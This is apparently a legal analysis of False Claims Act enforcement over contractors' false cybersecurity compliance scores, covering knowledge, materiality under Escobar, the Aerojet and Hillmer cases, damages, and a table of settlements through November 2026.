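The best evidence against MORSECORP came from a consultant it paid, who told it that its cybersecurity score was -142. A company that never hires a consultant never receives such evidence, so a rule based on what the contractor believed seems to reward companies for not checking their scores.

Congress wrote deliberate ignorance into the Act in 1986. The Senate committee responsible for the amendments wanted to reach the "ostrich" who fails to make simple inquiries. The idea goes back at least to *Derry v. Peek*, an 1889 English decision that the Court quoted in *SuperValu* on a person who "had shut his eyes to the facts" before making a false statement.

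This answer works well against a company that skips the assessment, because posting a score implies that somebody assessed the network. A company that makes up a score knows that it has no basis for the number. That can be enough under a traditional rule of fraud, cited by the Supreme Court, that a person may not assert something as fact while aware that they neither know nor believe it. A consultant's report is also much less dangerous to a company that acts on it. If MORSECORP had posted -142 in July 2022, the report would have been evidence of its honesty from then on, though the company might have lost contracts and faced questions about earlier invoices because of the score.

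The answer is weaker against a company that checks its compliance only briefly. Suppose the owner of the machine shop spends an afternoon ticking whichever of the 110 requirements the shop seems to meet. To prove deliberate ignorance, the government would need evidence that the owner suspected some of the ticks were wrong and avoided checking. The owner may only have been trying to save money. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports Small Business Administration estimates, cited by the Defense Department, that put costs at about $388,600 for a small business that can assess itself and $593,800 for one that needs outside certification. If those figures are roughly right, a brief assessment is weak evidence of deliberate ignorance.

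The deliberate-ignorance standard may have no effect when no outsider tests the system, because nobody asks what a contractor knew about a false score until somebody discovers that it is false. An insider may report it, but LOGZONE's false perfect score was discovered without one. National Law Review's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* attributes that case to a government audit. Parker Poe's *DOJ Cybersecurity Settlement Highlights Continued FCA Enforcement Risk for Government Contractors* (2026) identifies the audit as a "medium" assessment, in which government staff mostly review a contractor's documents and ask questions about them. If such a review lowered the score from 110 to -170, many of the gaps were probably visible in the company's own paperwork, which would be good evidence of recklessness, but the government had that evidence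 only because DIBCAC had assessed the company.

A contractor that fails an outside assessment also receives an account of its gaps, and can't easily claim later that it thought they were closed. The CMMC suspension therefore probably means fewer warnings like the one MORSECORP received, and fewer cases in which knowledge is easy to prove. The yearly affirmation partly makes up for this, because an official who has to sign personally has a reason to ask how the company arrived at its score, and refusing to ask would look bad in court.

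### Credit for self-disclosure

A company that finds a false score can reduce what it owes by reporting itself. Under the statute, a court may award double damages instead of triple if the violator gives the government everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation and cooperates fully. The violator must also come forward before any legal action has begun and without knowing of an investigation. MORSECORP corrected its score three months after a subpoena, too late to qualify. The Justice Department can be more flexible in settlements, where it gives credit for disclosing the violation, cooperating and fixing the problem.

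Many larger federal contracts include a clause, FAR 52.203-13, that requires the contractor to tell the government promptly if it has credible evidence that it has violated the False Claims Act.

Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor in California, and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, agreed to pay $1.75 million in a 2025 settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* that Aero Turbine failed to implement some of the more serious NIST SP 800-171 controls from January 2018 to February 2020. It also alleged that in June and July 2019 both companies gave files containing sensitive defense information to a software company based in Egypt, whose staff were not authorized to receive them. The two companies received credit in the settlement because, after learning of the issues, they sent the government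 several written disclosures, cooperated with its investigation and promptly fixed the problems.

Owning a contractor does not by itself make an investor liable. But the Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes a false claim, and the government alleged that Gallant had taken part in sharing the files. An owner that stays out of its company's security decisions would be much harder to hold liable.

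It is less clear what the two companies knew, and when. They settled claims that they had acted knowingly, yet the department praised them for coming forward after they learned of the issues. Both can be true if the companies had recklessly ignored the risk earlier, or if they kept billing for a while after they found out. The department did not say which, and no court found them liable. The department also did not say how much the credit was worth, so another contractor deciding whether to report itself can't learn much from the settlement amounts.

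### A criminal prosecution

An employer's self-disclosure can also lead to charges against an employee. On 9 December 2025, a federal grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, who had managed the security assessments of a cloud platform that the Army and other agencies used. SecurityWeek's *Former Accenture Employee Charged Over Cybersecurity Fraud* identifies her former employer as Accenture, which said it had brought the matter to the government itself and cooperated.

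*United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, brings charges under criminal statutes, not the False Claims Act. The charges are two counts of wire fraud (up to 20 years in prison each), one of major fraud against the United States (up to 10 years) and two of obstructing a federal audit (up to 5 years each).

In a civil case under the Act, the government has to show that each element is more likely true than not, whereas in a criminal case it must convince a unanimous jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The offences in this indictment also require an intent to defraud or deceive, so recklessness that would be enough under the Act would generally not be enough to convict.

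Some of the evidence against Hillmer resembles the evidence in the MORSECORP case. A colleague allegedly warned her repeatedly that the platform did not comply, and an outside firm allegedly told her that the company had not properly implemented more than 100 controls and readiness requirements. Those warnings might be nearly enough to prove knowledge in a civil case, but in a criminal trial the defence could argue that she disagreed with them or thought her colleagues were about to finish the work. A juror who found this reasonably possible should vote to acquit.

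Prosecutors therefore also need the allegations of concealment. According to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Cloud Fraud Former Federal Contractor Manager Hit With DOJ Indictment* (2025), they allege that Hillmer hid deficiencies from outside assessors and told others to hide the true state of the system during tests and demonstrations. People have little reason to hide the state of a system they believe complies. The assessors provided upfront verification, which the alleged scheme got past. However, their work produced dated, detailed statements that prosecutors can compare with the platform, and it is the basis of the obstruction counts.

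Hillmer asked the court to make prosecutors specify which statements were false, arguing that the indictment was too vague for her to prepare a defence. Judge Loren AliKhan refused on 17 June 2026. She found that prosecutors had already identified the relevant documents and five groups of security controls, in a case with more than 17 million pages of evidence. She did not rule on whether the allegations are true, and Hillmer is presumed innocent unless a jury convicts her.

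## Whether the government would have paid anyway

A contractor that knowingly reports a false cybersecurity score violates the Act only if the falsehood had a bearing on the government's decision to pay. This requirement, called materiality, gives an obvious defence to a machine shop that supplied the Army with sound brackets. The shop can argue that the Army received what it ordered and would have paid even if it had known about the shop's poor cybersecurity.

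### The test in *Escobar*

Under the Act, a falsehood is material if it has "a natural tendency to influence, or be capable of influencing," a payment. The leading decision on this definition is the US Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the case about the mental-health clinic with unqualified staff. The Court held that materiality depends on the likely or actual behaviour of the false statement's recipient. A fact can be material because a reasonable person would care about it, or because the defendant had reason to know that this particular customer did.

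The government had wanted an easier test, under which a violation is material whenever the defendant knows that the government would be entitled to refuse payment. The Court rejected that test, using an example. Suppose the government buys health services and requires contractors to use American-made staplers. Under the government's test, a clinic that did not disclose its foreign staplers would violate the Act, even if officials routinely paid clinics they knew were using them.

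Calling a contract term a "condition of payment" doesn't settle the question either. If it did, an agency could put that label on every term, and contractors subject to thousands of rules couldn't tell which ones mattered. But the lack of a label doesn't protect a contractor. If an agency ordered guns without specifying that they must shoot, any supplier would still know that the agency cared whether they did.

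The Court named several kinds of evidence for judges and juries to weigh:

- An express condition of payment is relevant but not decisive.
- It helps the government if the defendant knows that officials consistently refuse to pay in ordinary cases over the same kind of violation.
- It is "very strong evidence" against materiality if the government paid the particular claim in full with actual knowledge of the violation.
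- It is strong evidence against materiality if the government regularly pays that type of claim in full with such knowledge and has signalled no change in position.
- A minor or insubstantial violation is not material.

In a footnote, the Court also cited a 1931 New York case that treated a falsehood as material if it went to the essence of the bargain.

The argument that the government kept paying after learning the truth is often called the government-knowledge defence. It has force because materiality depends on how an official would act if they knew the truth, and in these cases an official knew and paid. But the official may have had other reasons to pay, so the payment is only evidence that the misstatement was immaterial.

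Bradley's *A Decade Later, Escobar Is Still Shaping FCA Cases* (2026) notes that the Court gave no definitive test for what is material. According to *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026), lower courts have relied most on the essence of the bargain. It describes a case in which a medical practice billed Medicare after its corporate registration had lapsed. The Fourth Circuit held that the lapse was not material, and contrasted it with a doctor's lack of a medical licence. In another case, a company supplied an airbase in Iraq with guards who had not met the contract's marksmanship standard. The same court thought it common sense that knowing the guards could not shoot straight would influence the decision to pay.

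Cybersecurity falls between these cases. The Army doesn't hire the machine shop to run a secure network, but it shares its drawings on the condition that the shop protects them.

It is also unclear how likely a refusal to pay has to be. Mann, in *Opinion analysis*, reads *Escobar* as requiring a falsehood so serious that the government would have withheld payment. The statute's wording is looser, because a falsehood need only be capable of influencing payment, and a fact can influence a decision without reversing it. An Army official who had learned that the shop's score was 96 instead of 110 might have demanded a repair plan and then paid. On Mann's reading, the false score was probably not material, but the government could argue that it met the statute's looser test.

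### What Aerojet told its customers

*United States ex rel. Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne* is the cybersecurity case that went furthest in court. Aerojet makes propulsion systems for missiles and spacecraft. Brian Markus, its former senior director for cybersecurity, filed a qui tam suit in October 2015. The Justice Department declined to take over the suit in 2018, and Markus continued without the government.

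The case predates assessment scores. It concerned a 2013 version of clause 7012 and a similar NASA clause. The defense clause required a shorter list of 59 controls. It let contractors explain to officials why a control did not apply or how they had achieved the same protection by other means. The NASA clause had no such allowance.

According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum and Order Re* (2022), Aerojet had told the Defense Department and NASA several times that it did not comply with cybersecurity requirements. It sent agencies a table showing its status on each control and discussed the problem in meetings and calls, although there is no record of what was said. Officials were also working with the company on a waiver.

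Markus argued that these disclosures made the problem look smaller than it was. The US Department of Justice's *United States' Statement of Interest in Connection with Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2021) compares them with a 2014 audit by an outside firm, Emagined Security. The auditors found that Aerojet fully met 5 of the 59 controls, partly met 35 and did not meet 19. Aerojet's table listed 10 controls as in place. In a letter to the Air Force, the company wrote that it complied with most of the requirements and indicated that it complied at least partly with all of them.

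The difference between 5 controls and 10 might look minor on its own, since an official who read the table could already see that Aerojet was far from full compliance. The 19 unmet controls are much harder to call minor. An auditing firm had also broken into Aerojet's network within four hours, and the court saw no evidence that the agencies knew about the audit findings.

The parties also disagreed about several 2013 breaches, in which large amounts of data left the network of Rocketdyne, which was merging with Aerojet. Aerojet said it had not controlled that network at the time. But the companies later integrated their systems, and the court found no evidence that anyone had acted on the recommendations in an outside firm's report about the breaches.

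### The rulings of 2019 and 2022

Aerojet first asked Judge William Shubb to dismiss the case. In ruling on that request, he had to assume that Markus's allegations were true. He rejected all of the company's arguments on materiality in *Markus v. Aerojet RocketDyne Holdings, Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2019).

Aerojet mainly argued that its customers knew it did not comply. Shubb answered that a partial disclosure does not excuse a contractor that leaves out material violations. One of Aerojet's own exhibits, which helped Markus, showed that the Defense Department had told a contracting officer that it could not waive the security rules, even for an urgent contract. The officer could still award the contract, but Aerojet could not handle controlled technical information until it fully complied. A department representative who had relied on Aerojet's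 letter thought that full compliance would be "relatively simple", which suggests that the company's description of its gaps had affected how officials dealt with them.

The company also pointed out that both agencies had signed new contracts with it after the government began investigating Markus's allegations. Shubb held that those contracts were not at issue and might have involved different circumstances. The test was whether the alleged misstatements were material when the government signed the earlier contracts or paid under them. He also drew no conclusion from the Justice Department's decision not to take over the suit, which might only reflect limited staff or confidence in Markus's lawyer.

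Aerojet then argued that the government was buying rocket engines and missile defence technology, not cybersecurity. But Aerojet needed sensitive technical information to do the work, so its security could affect how much of the work it was able to do. The same reasoning would apply to any contractor that needs CUI to do its job, including the machine shop.

Aerojet argued last that the whole defense industry fell short, and that the department's repeated rule changes and efforts to ease the burden showed it had never expected full compliance. Shubb replied that the extent of a company's compliance could still matter, even if nobody expected perfection. Aerojet had not shown that the government had paid a company it knew to be as far from compliance as Aerojet was.

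Shubb dismissed a separate conspiracy claim because a company cannot legally conspire with its own subsidiary or employees. The two fraud claims went forward.

By 2022 both sides were asking for judgment without a trial, so Shubb had to look at evidence instead of allegations. Markus had listed 18 contracts. Shubb excluded six that the agencies had awarded after the suit began and five more because there was no evidence that they contained the security clauses, which left seven.

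Markus's claim of promissory fraud, also called fraudulent inducement, survived, so he could try to prove that Aerojet had won the seven contracts by misrepresenting its security. His false certification claim failed because his only example was an invoice under a contract that Aerojet had signed after he sued. The ruling therefore did not decide whether a contractor makes any representation about its cybersecurity by submitting an ordinary invoice for rocket engines.

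Shubb left materiality for a jury. The contracts expressly required compliance, and a jury could infer that compliance mattered to the agencies because they could not protect their information without knowing who complied. Officials had kept paying, but the gaps in Aerojet's disclosures left it unclear whether they had "actual knowledge" of the violations. Aerojet also offered evidence of payments to other noncompliant contractors, but Shubb could not tell how similar their violations were to Aerojet's.

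Neither ruling found that Aerojet's alleged misstatements were material. In 2019 Shubb held that Markus had alleged enough for the case to continue, and in 2022 he held that a reasonable jury might agree with Markus. Both rulings came from a single trial judge, so other courts need not follow them.

### $19 billion or nothing

Markus asked the court to set damages at $19,044,039,117, three times the total invoiced under the contracts he said Aerojet had won by fraud. He treated roughly $6.3 billion of goods and services as worthless. Aerojet argued that the government had lost nothing because it had received what it ordered. Shubb found that the evidence did not yet support either position and left damages to the jury as well.

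The Justice Department had argued for a middle position. It said the government had paid for both rocket engines and secure storage of its technical data, so it could have received less than it paid for even if the engines worked and nobody stole the data. The department cited a case about a supplier that sold brake shoes to the Army without doing the required testing. An appeals court upheld damages because none of the shoes came with the assurance that testing provides.

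This is a good argument that there was some loss, but it doesn't show how much. Aerojet's contracts presumably did not list a price for secure storage, so a jury would have had to estimate how much less an informed customer would have paid.

The jury never had to decide whether the government would have paid anyway. The trial began on 26 April 2022, according to National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement*, and the parties settled on its second day. The US Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million to Resolve False Claims Act* reports that Aerojet agreed to pay $9 million, of which Markus received $2.61 million. The settlement did not determine liability.

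Courts have still issued few contested rulings on this question. Hogan Lovells (2026) counts 16 settlements under the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative by the end of 2025, seven of them from that year. The government had filed its own complaint in only one whistleblower case, Georgia Tech, which settled before the court ruled on the university's challenge to materiality. The firm describes the government's theories as "largely untested by the courts". Contractors deciding whether to settle therefore have little to go on besides the two Aerojet opinions, which probably have more influence than a trial judge's rulings normally would.

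### How much the government has to know

The Justice Department takes a narrow view of the government-knowledge defence. It argued in the Aerojet case that the defence requires officials to have known about the particular violations at issue, "in the same way, to the same degree, and for the same duration". It also argued that hearing an accusation is different from knowing that it is true. Whistleblowers accuse contractors in hundreds of suits a year, and the government can't cancel a contract over each one. The appeals court that reconsidered *Escobar* drew the same distinction. State regulators had received complaints about the clinic but did not discover the full extent of its violations until well after the suit began.

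Suppose the machine shop tells the Army that it hasn't finished rolling out multifactor authentication, and the Army pays its next invoice in full. The shop doesn't mention that it never scans for vulnerabilities and that its laptops are unencrypted. The payment is good evidence that the authentication gap was not material, but poor evidence about the scanning and the laptops, because the Army didn't know about those problems when it paid.

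The shop would have a much stronger defence if it had sent a complete and accurate list of its gaps to an official who could stop payment, and that official had read it and paid anyway. A vague disclosure would be harder to judge. If the shop reported that "some" laptops were unencrypted when all thirty were, the official might have accepted two or three unencrypted laptops but not thirty. Under Shubb's approach, a jury would probably have to decide.

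The department's standard seems too strict if courts apply it literally. Officials rarely learn how badly a contractor has fallen short and for how long, especially when the contractor grades itself, so almost no contractor could meet the standard. Under *Escobar*, the question is only whether the government knew that "certain requirements were violated". An official who knew that a contractor lacked most of the important controls, and paid without asking for details, has shown a good deal about what mattered to the agency.

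Continued payment is not conclusive even when the agency knew everything, because it may have had no good alternative. The Justice Department cited a court that gave little weight to continued payment for supplies to American troops in a war zone. An agency that needs an engine only one company can build might pay despite a serious security failure. This explanation would be less convincing if the company made brackets that a dozen other shops could make.

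Widespread noncompliance is a harder case. Aerojet produced statements in which dozens of contractors had told the government they did not comply. The Justice Department answered that these gave little information about how serious the violations were, how long they had lasted, or whether the government had paid in full. Assessment scores now make it easier to compare contractors' compliance, since the scores are all in one database. Clause 7019 does not set a minimum score.

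Suppose the database shows that most of the Army's bracket suppliers score between 80 and 100, and the Army pays them all in full. A shop that reported 110 when its true score was 96 could reasonably argue that reporting 96 would have made no difference. LOGZONE, which reported 110 and got -170 from the government's assessors, could not use this argument unless the Navy was also knowingly paying suppliers with scores around -170. The shop's argument would fail if the Army had used the scores to choose between two similar bids. A false 110 might have won the contract over an honest competitor's 100, even though the Army was willing to buy from companies with lower scores.

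A contractor might instead try to show that nobody used its score. In a Ninth Circuit case that the Justice Department discussed, a contractor allegedly submitted project reports in the wrong format. The court found that the reports were not material because the agency considered them unhelpful and did not use them. If the Army's contracting officer checked only that the machine shop had a score on file, and never looked at the number, the shop could make a similar argument. The government would have to answer that a reasonable official would care about the difference between a good score and a terrible one, which is easier to argue when the gap is 280 points than when it is 14.

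### A gap that nobody exploited

The absence of a breach does little to show that a contractor's missing control was immaterial, because an official has to decide whether to pay before anyone knows whether an attacker will find the gap. Similarly, a guard who can't shoot is worth less to an airbase even in a year when nobody attacks.

Which control is missing matters more. The Defense Department's scoring method offers a rough guide. If the machine shop's only failure was letting staff reuse old passwords, which is worth 1 point, it could fairly call the violation minor. It would struggle to say the same about never scanning for vulnerabilities, which is worth 5. But the points measure risk, not how officials respond to it. The government would have a better case if a contracting officer testified that the army had refused or delayed payment over a similar gap.

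The absence of a breach matters more for damages. The Justice Department acknowledged in the Aerojet case that a breach could reduce, or conceivably eliminate, the value of the engines. Without a breach, the government has only the more modest argument that it paid for protection it did not get.

### Materiality after the suspension

Since the Defense Department suspended outside certification in July 2026, contractors have had a new argument: if meeting the security requirements mattered to the department, it would not have stopped checking.

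The department's own explanations give this argument some support. Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) quotes Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, as saying the change would remove "paralyzing costs". According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026), the department said it would focus on "tangible cyber hygiene rather than administrative overhead". A defence lawyer could read both statements to a jury and suggest that the department no longer cared about overhead such as a missing document or a few unmet requirements. The lawyer could add that the Justice Department brings these cases, but materiality depends on the agency that pays. Hogan Lovells observes that the Initiative enforces cybersecurity terms "even when contracting agencies themselves do not".

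The government can reply that the department gave up a way of checking but kept the 110 requirements and the affirmation. The department can also care about an answer without paying someone to verify it. An employer who never checks degrees may still reject an applicant who admits to having none. Without an outside assessor, the contractor's own statement is often all an official has to rely on, so a false statement may be more likely to influence the decision.

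The government's position seems stronger, particularly for older payments. Aerojet argued that the Defense Department "abandoned" the 2013 security clause by amending it two years later. The Justice Department replied that a later amendment can't make an earlier violation immaterial, because companies could then escape liability whenever the rules changed. That fits *Escobar*, under which materiality depends on a statement's effect on the person who received it, since a decision made in 2026 could not have influenced an official who paid an invoice in 2024.

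What the contractor misstated matters for payments after the suspension. If a company falsely claims an outside certificate after its contracting officer has removed that requirement, the government would need other evidence that the certificate mattered, such as its use in choosing between bidders. A false claim to have implemented the 110 requirements is different because the contract still calls for them.

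How the department treats contractors that fail its own assessments could weaken the argument for materiality more than the suspension itself. If DIBCAC found that a company had failed dozens of 5-point requirements, and the department kept paying in full without asking for repairs, the company would have evidence of what Aerojet could not clearly establish, that the government actually knew of the failures when it paid. Other contractors with similar failures would cite those payments too. But if the department withheld payments or insisted on repairs, the government could show a jury how officials respond when they learn of such failures.

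## Damages and the settlement record

A contractor that loses a case under the Act owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalties are simple to calculate. The loss is much harder to calculate when the contractor delivered a sound product but neglected its cybersecurity, and nearly every contractor has settled before a court had to determine the loss.

### The penalty for each claim

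Each violation carries a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619, according to Phillips & Cohen's *False Claims Act Penalties Annual Increase for Inflation*. The range normally rises each year with inflation, but it did not in 2026. The White House budget director told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the price data the formula requires (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

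In contract cases a claim is usually an invoice, so total penalties depend on how often the contractor bills. Georgia Tech's two contracts produced roughly 57 invoices. If a court had found all of them false, penalties at current rates would have been between $815,556 and about $1.63 million. The university's affiliate settled the whole case for $875,000, slightly more than the minimum penalties.

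A court can impose penalties even if the government lost almost nothing. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), a medical practice's 214 false claims for laboratory tests cost Medicare $755.54. The Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million, nearly all of it penalties.

Courts count violations differently for a subcontractor, which may never invoice the government. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a supplier sent a radio manufacturer three shipments of falsely marked electron tubes, and the manufacturer then billed the government 35 times. The Supreme Court counted three violations by the supplier because it had committed three acts that caused false claims.

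### What the government lost

*Bornstein* also describes the usual measure of loss, under which the government recovers the difference between the market value of the goods it received and what they would have been worth as promised. This works well for mislabelled tubes, because better tubes sell for more. But a bracket made from carelessly stored drawings is physically the same as one made from securely stored drawings, so a contractor can argue that the government lost nothing.

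The government can argue for damages equal to the full contract price if it received no value or would never have signed the contract had it known the truth. Courts have accepted this argument in some research-funding cases. In *Longhi v. Lithium Power Technologies* (2009), a company had misrepresented itself to win federal small-business research awards. The Fifth Circuit allowed the government to recover everything it had paid, partly because the awards had given it no tangible benefit and were meant for eligible companies.

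*United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), which also limited how the government can prove a company's knowledge, is a closer match for most cybersecurity cases. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission while allegedly hiding conflicts of interest. The trial judge told jurors to ignore the value of the company's work when calculating damages, and they awarded everything the agency had paid. The appeals court threw out that award and held that the government must prove how much the conflicts reduced the work's value. The government could still recover the full price if it proved the work was worthless.

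On that reasoning, even if the Army shows that it would have refused to buy from a shop with unencrypted laptops, it still has to account for the 500 usable brackets it has.

Suppose the Army paid the machine shop $600,000 for brackets through 12 monthly invoices, and a court found that all 12 were knowingly false. If the Army's loss was the full price, the shop would owe $1.8 million in damages plus between $171,696 and $343,428 in penalties, or roughly $2 million in all. If the loss was zero, the shop would owe only the penalties.

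The Justice Department's middle position in the Aerojet case would produce a figure in between. If a jury decided that the Army would have paid 5% less for brackets from a shop with poor security, the loss would be $30,000. Tripling that and adding penalties gives between about $262,000 and $433,000. Evidence for the 5% would be hard to find. A jury might look at what the shop saved by skipping the controls, but the saving could be much larger or smaller than the Army's loss.

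Damages also depend on whether the court subtracts the brackets' value of $570,000 before or after tripling. Subtracting it from the full price before tripling would give damages of $90,000, while tripling the full price first would give $1.23 million. In *United States v. Anchor Mortgage* (2013), a case about fraudulently obtained loan guarantees, the Seventh Circuit held that courts should subtract the value first.

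The stakes are much higher for large contractors. If the contract in the example were for $600 million, still billed in 12 invoices, the penalties would be the same, but the damages could range from nothing to $1.8 billion, depending on how the court measured the loss. Neither side can predict the result with much confidence, so both have a strong reason to settle.

### Why settlements come to about double

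ILC Dover and its affiliate agreed to pay $13 million, of which $6.5 million was restitution, the part of a settlement that compensates the government for its loss. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor* (2026) infers from these figures that the government used a multiplier of two. Companies have a reason to want the restitution figure in the agreement, because federal tax law generally lets them deduct only the part of a government settlement that the agreement identifies as restitution or as the cost of coming into compliance.

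Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518, including $972,628 in restitution, a multiplier of 2.1. According to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026), the allegations were that one network did not meet NIST SP 800-171 requirements from April 2020 to December 2023. The announcement does not explain how the government valued that failure.

At triple damages, the same losses would have cost ILC Dover $19.5 million and Honeywell about $2.9 million, before any penalties. Both companies therefore paid about a third less than that and avoided the penalties. Because the restitution figure is negotiated, this comparison understates the discount if the government could have proved a larger loss at trial, and overstates it if a jury would have found no loss.

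The multiplier varies by case. According to Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025*, Aero Turbine and its private equity owner paid about 1.5 times the loss after disclosing their problems. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* confirms that cooperation, which includes helping the government calculate its losses, can lower the multiplier. Reducing it from 2 to 1.5 cuts the settlement by a quarter, which gives other contractors a rough idea of what disclosure might be worth.

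Illumina paid $9.8 million, of which $4.3 million was restitution, so the total was nearly 2.3 times the loss. Mintz suggests the department may have thought Illumina's failures were particularly egregious. It is also possible that the parties agreed on a total first and then argued over how much of it to call restitution. Illumina denied the allegations.

Aerojet's $9 million settlement is the extreme case, because the whistleblower had sought about 2,000 times as much. The gap reflects his theory of damages more than the department's leniency.

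### The settlements since 2022

The Justice Department's press releases usually give the total but not the restitution, so most of the restitution column is blank.

| Defendant | Date announced | Amount | Restitution | Who started the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Health Services | March 2022 | $930,000 | – | Whistleblowers |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | – | Whistleblower |
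| Jelly Bean Communications Design | March 2023 | $293,771 | – | Government |
| Verizon Business Network Services | September 2023 | $4,091,317 | – | Government, after the company's disclosure |
| Insight Global | May 2024 | $2.7 million | – | Whistleblower |
| Guidehouse and Nan McKay | June 2024 | $11.3 million | – | Whistleblower |
| ASRC Federal Data Solutions | October 2024 | $306,722 | – | Government |
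| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | – | Whistleblower |
| Health Net Federal Services and Centene | February 2025 | $11.2 million | – | Government |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | – | Whistleblower |
| Raytheon, RTX and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | – | Whistleblower |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | July 2025 | $1.75 million | – | Government, after the companies' disclosure |
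| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | $4.3 million | Whistleblower |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | – | Whistleblowers |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | $421,234 | – | Whistleblower |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | – | Government |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2,042,518 | $972,628 | Whistleblower |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | $6.5 million | Whistleblower |
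| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | $5 million | – | Whistleblowers |

The early cases mostly concerned personal data or civilian services. Insight Global, for example, handled contact tracing for Pennsylvania during the pandemic, and Guidehouse and Nan McKay worked on New York's rental-assistance program. Since late 2024, most defendants have been defense contractors or universities doing defense research.

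The largest government-initiated case in the table involved Health Net, which administered health benefits for military families. According to the Justice Department's fiscal 2025 fact sheet, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*, the company allegedly failed to scan for known vulnerabilities on time and ignored warnings from internal and outside auditors.

The most recent settlement is with Johnson Controls, which sold heating and cooling equipment and other building products to NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) reports that the allegations covered 25 contracts or subcontracts between January 2018 and August 2025. The company allegedly lacked adequate security plans and adequate plans for fixing security gaps. It also allegedly failed to control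 access to protected information because it had too little knowledge of its own systems or control over them. Steptoe's *Paper Trail Liability* (2026) interprets the government's allegation to be that the poor documentation led to the failure to control access.

The Johnson Controls settlement shows how hard the loss is to measure. The agencies presumably got working air conditioners, and Crowell & Moring notes that the settlement agreement does not identify the kind of protected information involved. An outsider therefore can't tell whether $5 million was high or low for the alleged failures.

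### Nine settlements and $52 million

The Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. Settlements and judgments under the whole Act totaled more than $6.8 billion that year, including more than $5.7 billion from health care. Cybersecurity made up less than 1% of the total. The total is somewhat inflated because it includes large judgments still on appeal, including one for $1.6 billion, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Without that judgment, cybersecurity's share would be about 1%.

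The table has only eight settlements from fiscal 2025, totaling about $38 million. The ninth is probably with Hill ASC, an information technology company that agreed in July 2025 to pay at least $14.75 million, which would bring the total to about $53 million. That case was largely about billing for unqualified staff, but the company had also allegedly charged for cybersecurity services it was not approved to sell. If it is the ninth, ILC Dover's $13 million settlement is the largest over a contractor's own security, but not the largest that the department counts as cybersecurity fraud.

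Published counts differ for similar reasons. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) counts 15 settlements from the start of the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to March 2026, while Hogan Lovells counts 16 by the end of 2025. Arnold & Porter calls ILC Dover the 17th and says 11 of the 17 began with whistleblowers. Its numbers match the table without Aerojet, whose whistleblower sued six years before the Initiative began. Hogan Lovells may have counted Guidehouse and Nan McKay separately. Mayer Brown adds that the department no longer refers to the Initiative by name, which makes it harder to decide which settlements to count.

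The department also reports that cybersecurity recoveries more than tripled in each of the past two years. That is accurate, but there are so few cases that one or two large settlements can create or hide a trend. The table has two settlements from fiscal 2023, worth about $4.4 million, and two from fiscal 2024, worth $14 million. The three from fiscal 2026 total about $3 million, but then ILC Dover and Johnson Controls agreed to pay $18 million within two weeks of each other.

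The typical settlement is also much smaller than those in the headline cases. Half of the 19 in the table were for $2.7 million or less, and seven were for $1.25 million or less.

### Buyers, suppliers and owners

A company can end up paying for security failures that happened before it owned the business. In May 2025, Raytheon, its parent RTX and two Nightwing companies agreed to pay $8.4 million over alleged failures on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021, although nobody reported a breach. According to Alston & Bird, Raytheon kept protected defense information on a development network called "1.0" that had no system security plan.

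Raytheon sold the business in March 2024, almost three years after the alleged violations ended, and its new owner renamed it Nightwing. The government still named Nightwing as a "successor in liability", meaning a company that takes on a predecessor's legal responsibility along with its business.

Whether a buyer takes on such liability usually depends on the form of the sale. A buyer of a whole company also takes on its debts and legal problems, because the company remains the same legal person under a new owner. A buyer that takes only the company's equipment and contracts generally leaves the old liabilities with the seller, unless it agrees to assume them or the new business is in substance a continuation of the old one. No court ruled on which of these rules applied to Nightwing.

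The whistleblower, a former Raytheon engineering director, had sued in August 2021. Such suits start under seal, so a buyer that checked public court records before the sale might not have found this one. But a buyer that asked for the network's security plan could have learned that none existed.

Alston & Bird reports that in May 2020 Raytheon told certain government customers that the network did not comply and that it was building a replacement. Telling them could have supported a government-knowledge defence that many other defendants lacked, though not for earlier invoices or for customers who never received the warning.

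The alleged failures in the Honeywell case occurred at a business unit of Honeywell International, but the company that agreed to the settlement was Honeywell Aerospace, which had become a separate public company about two months earlier.

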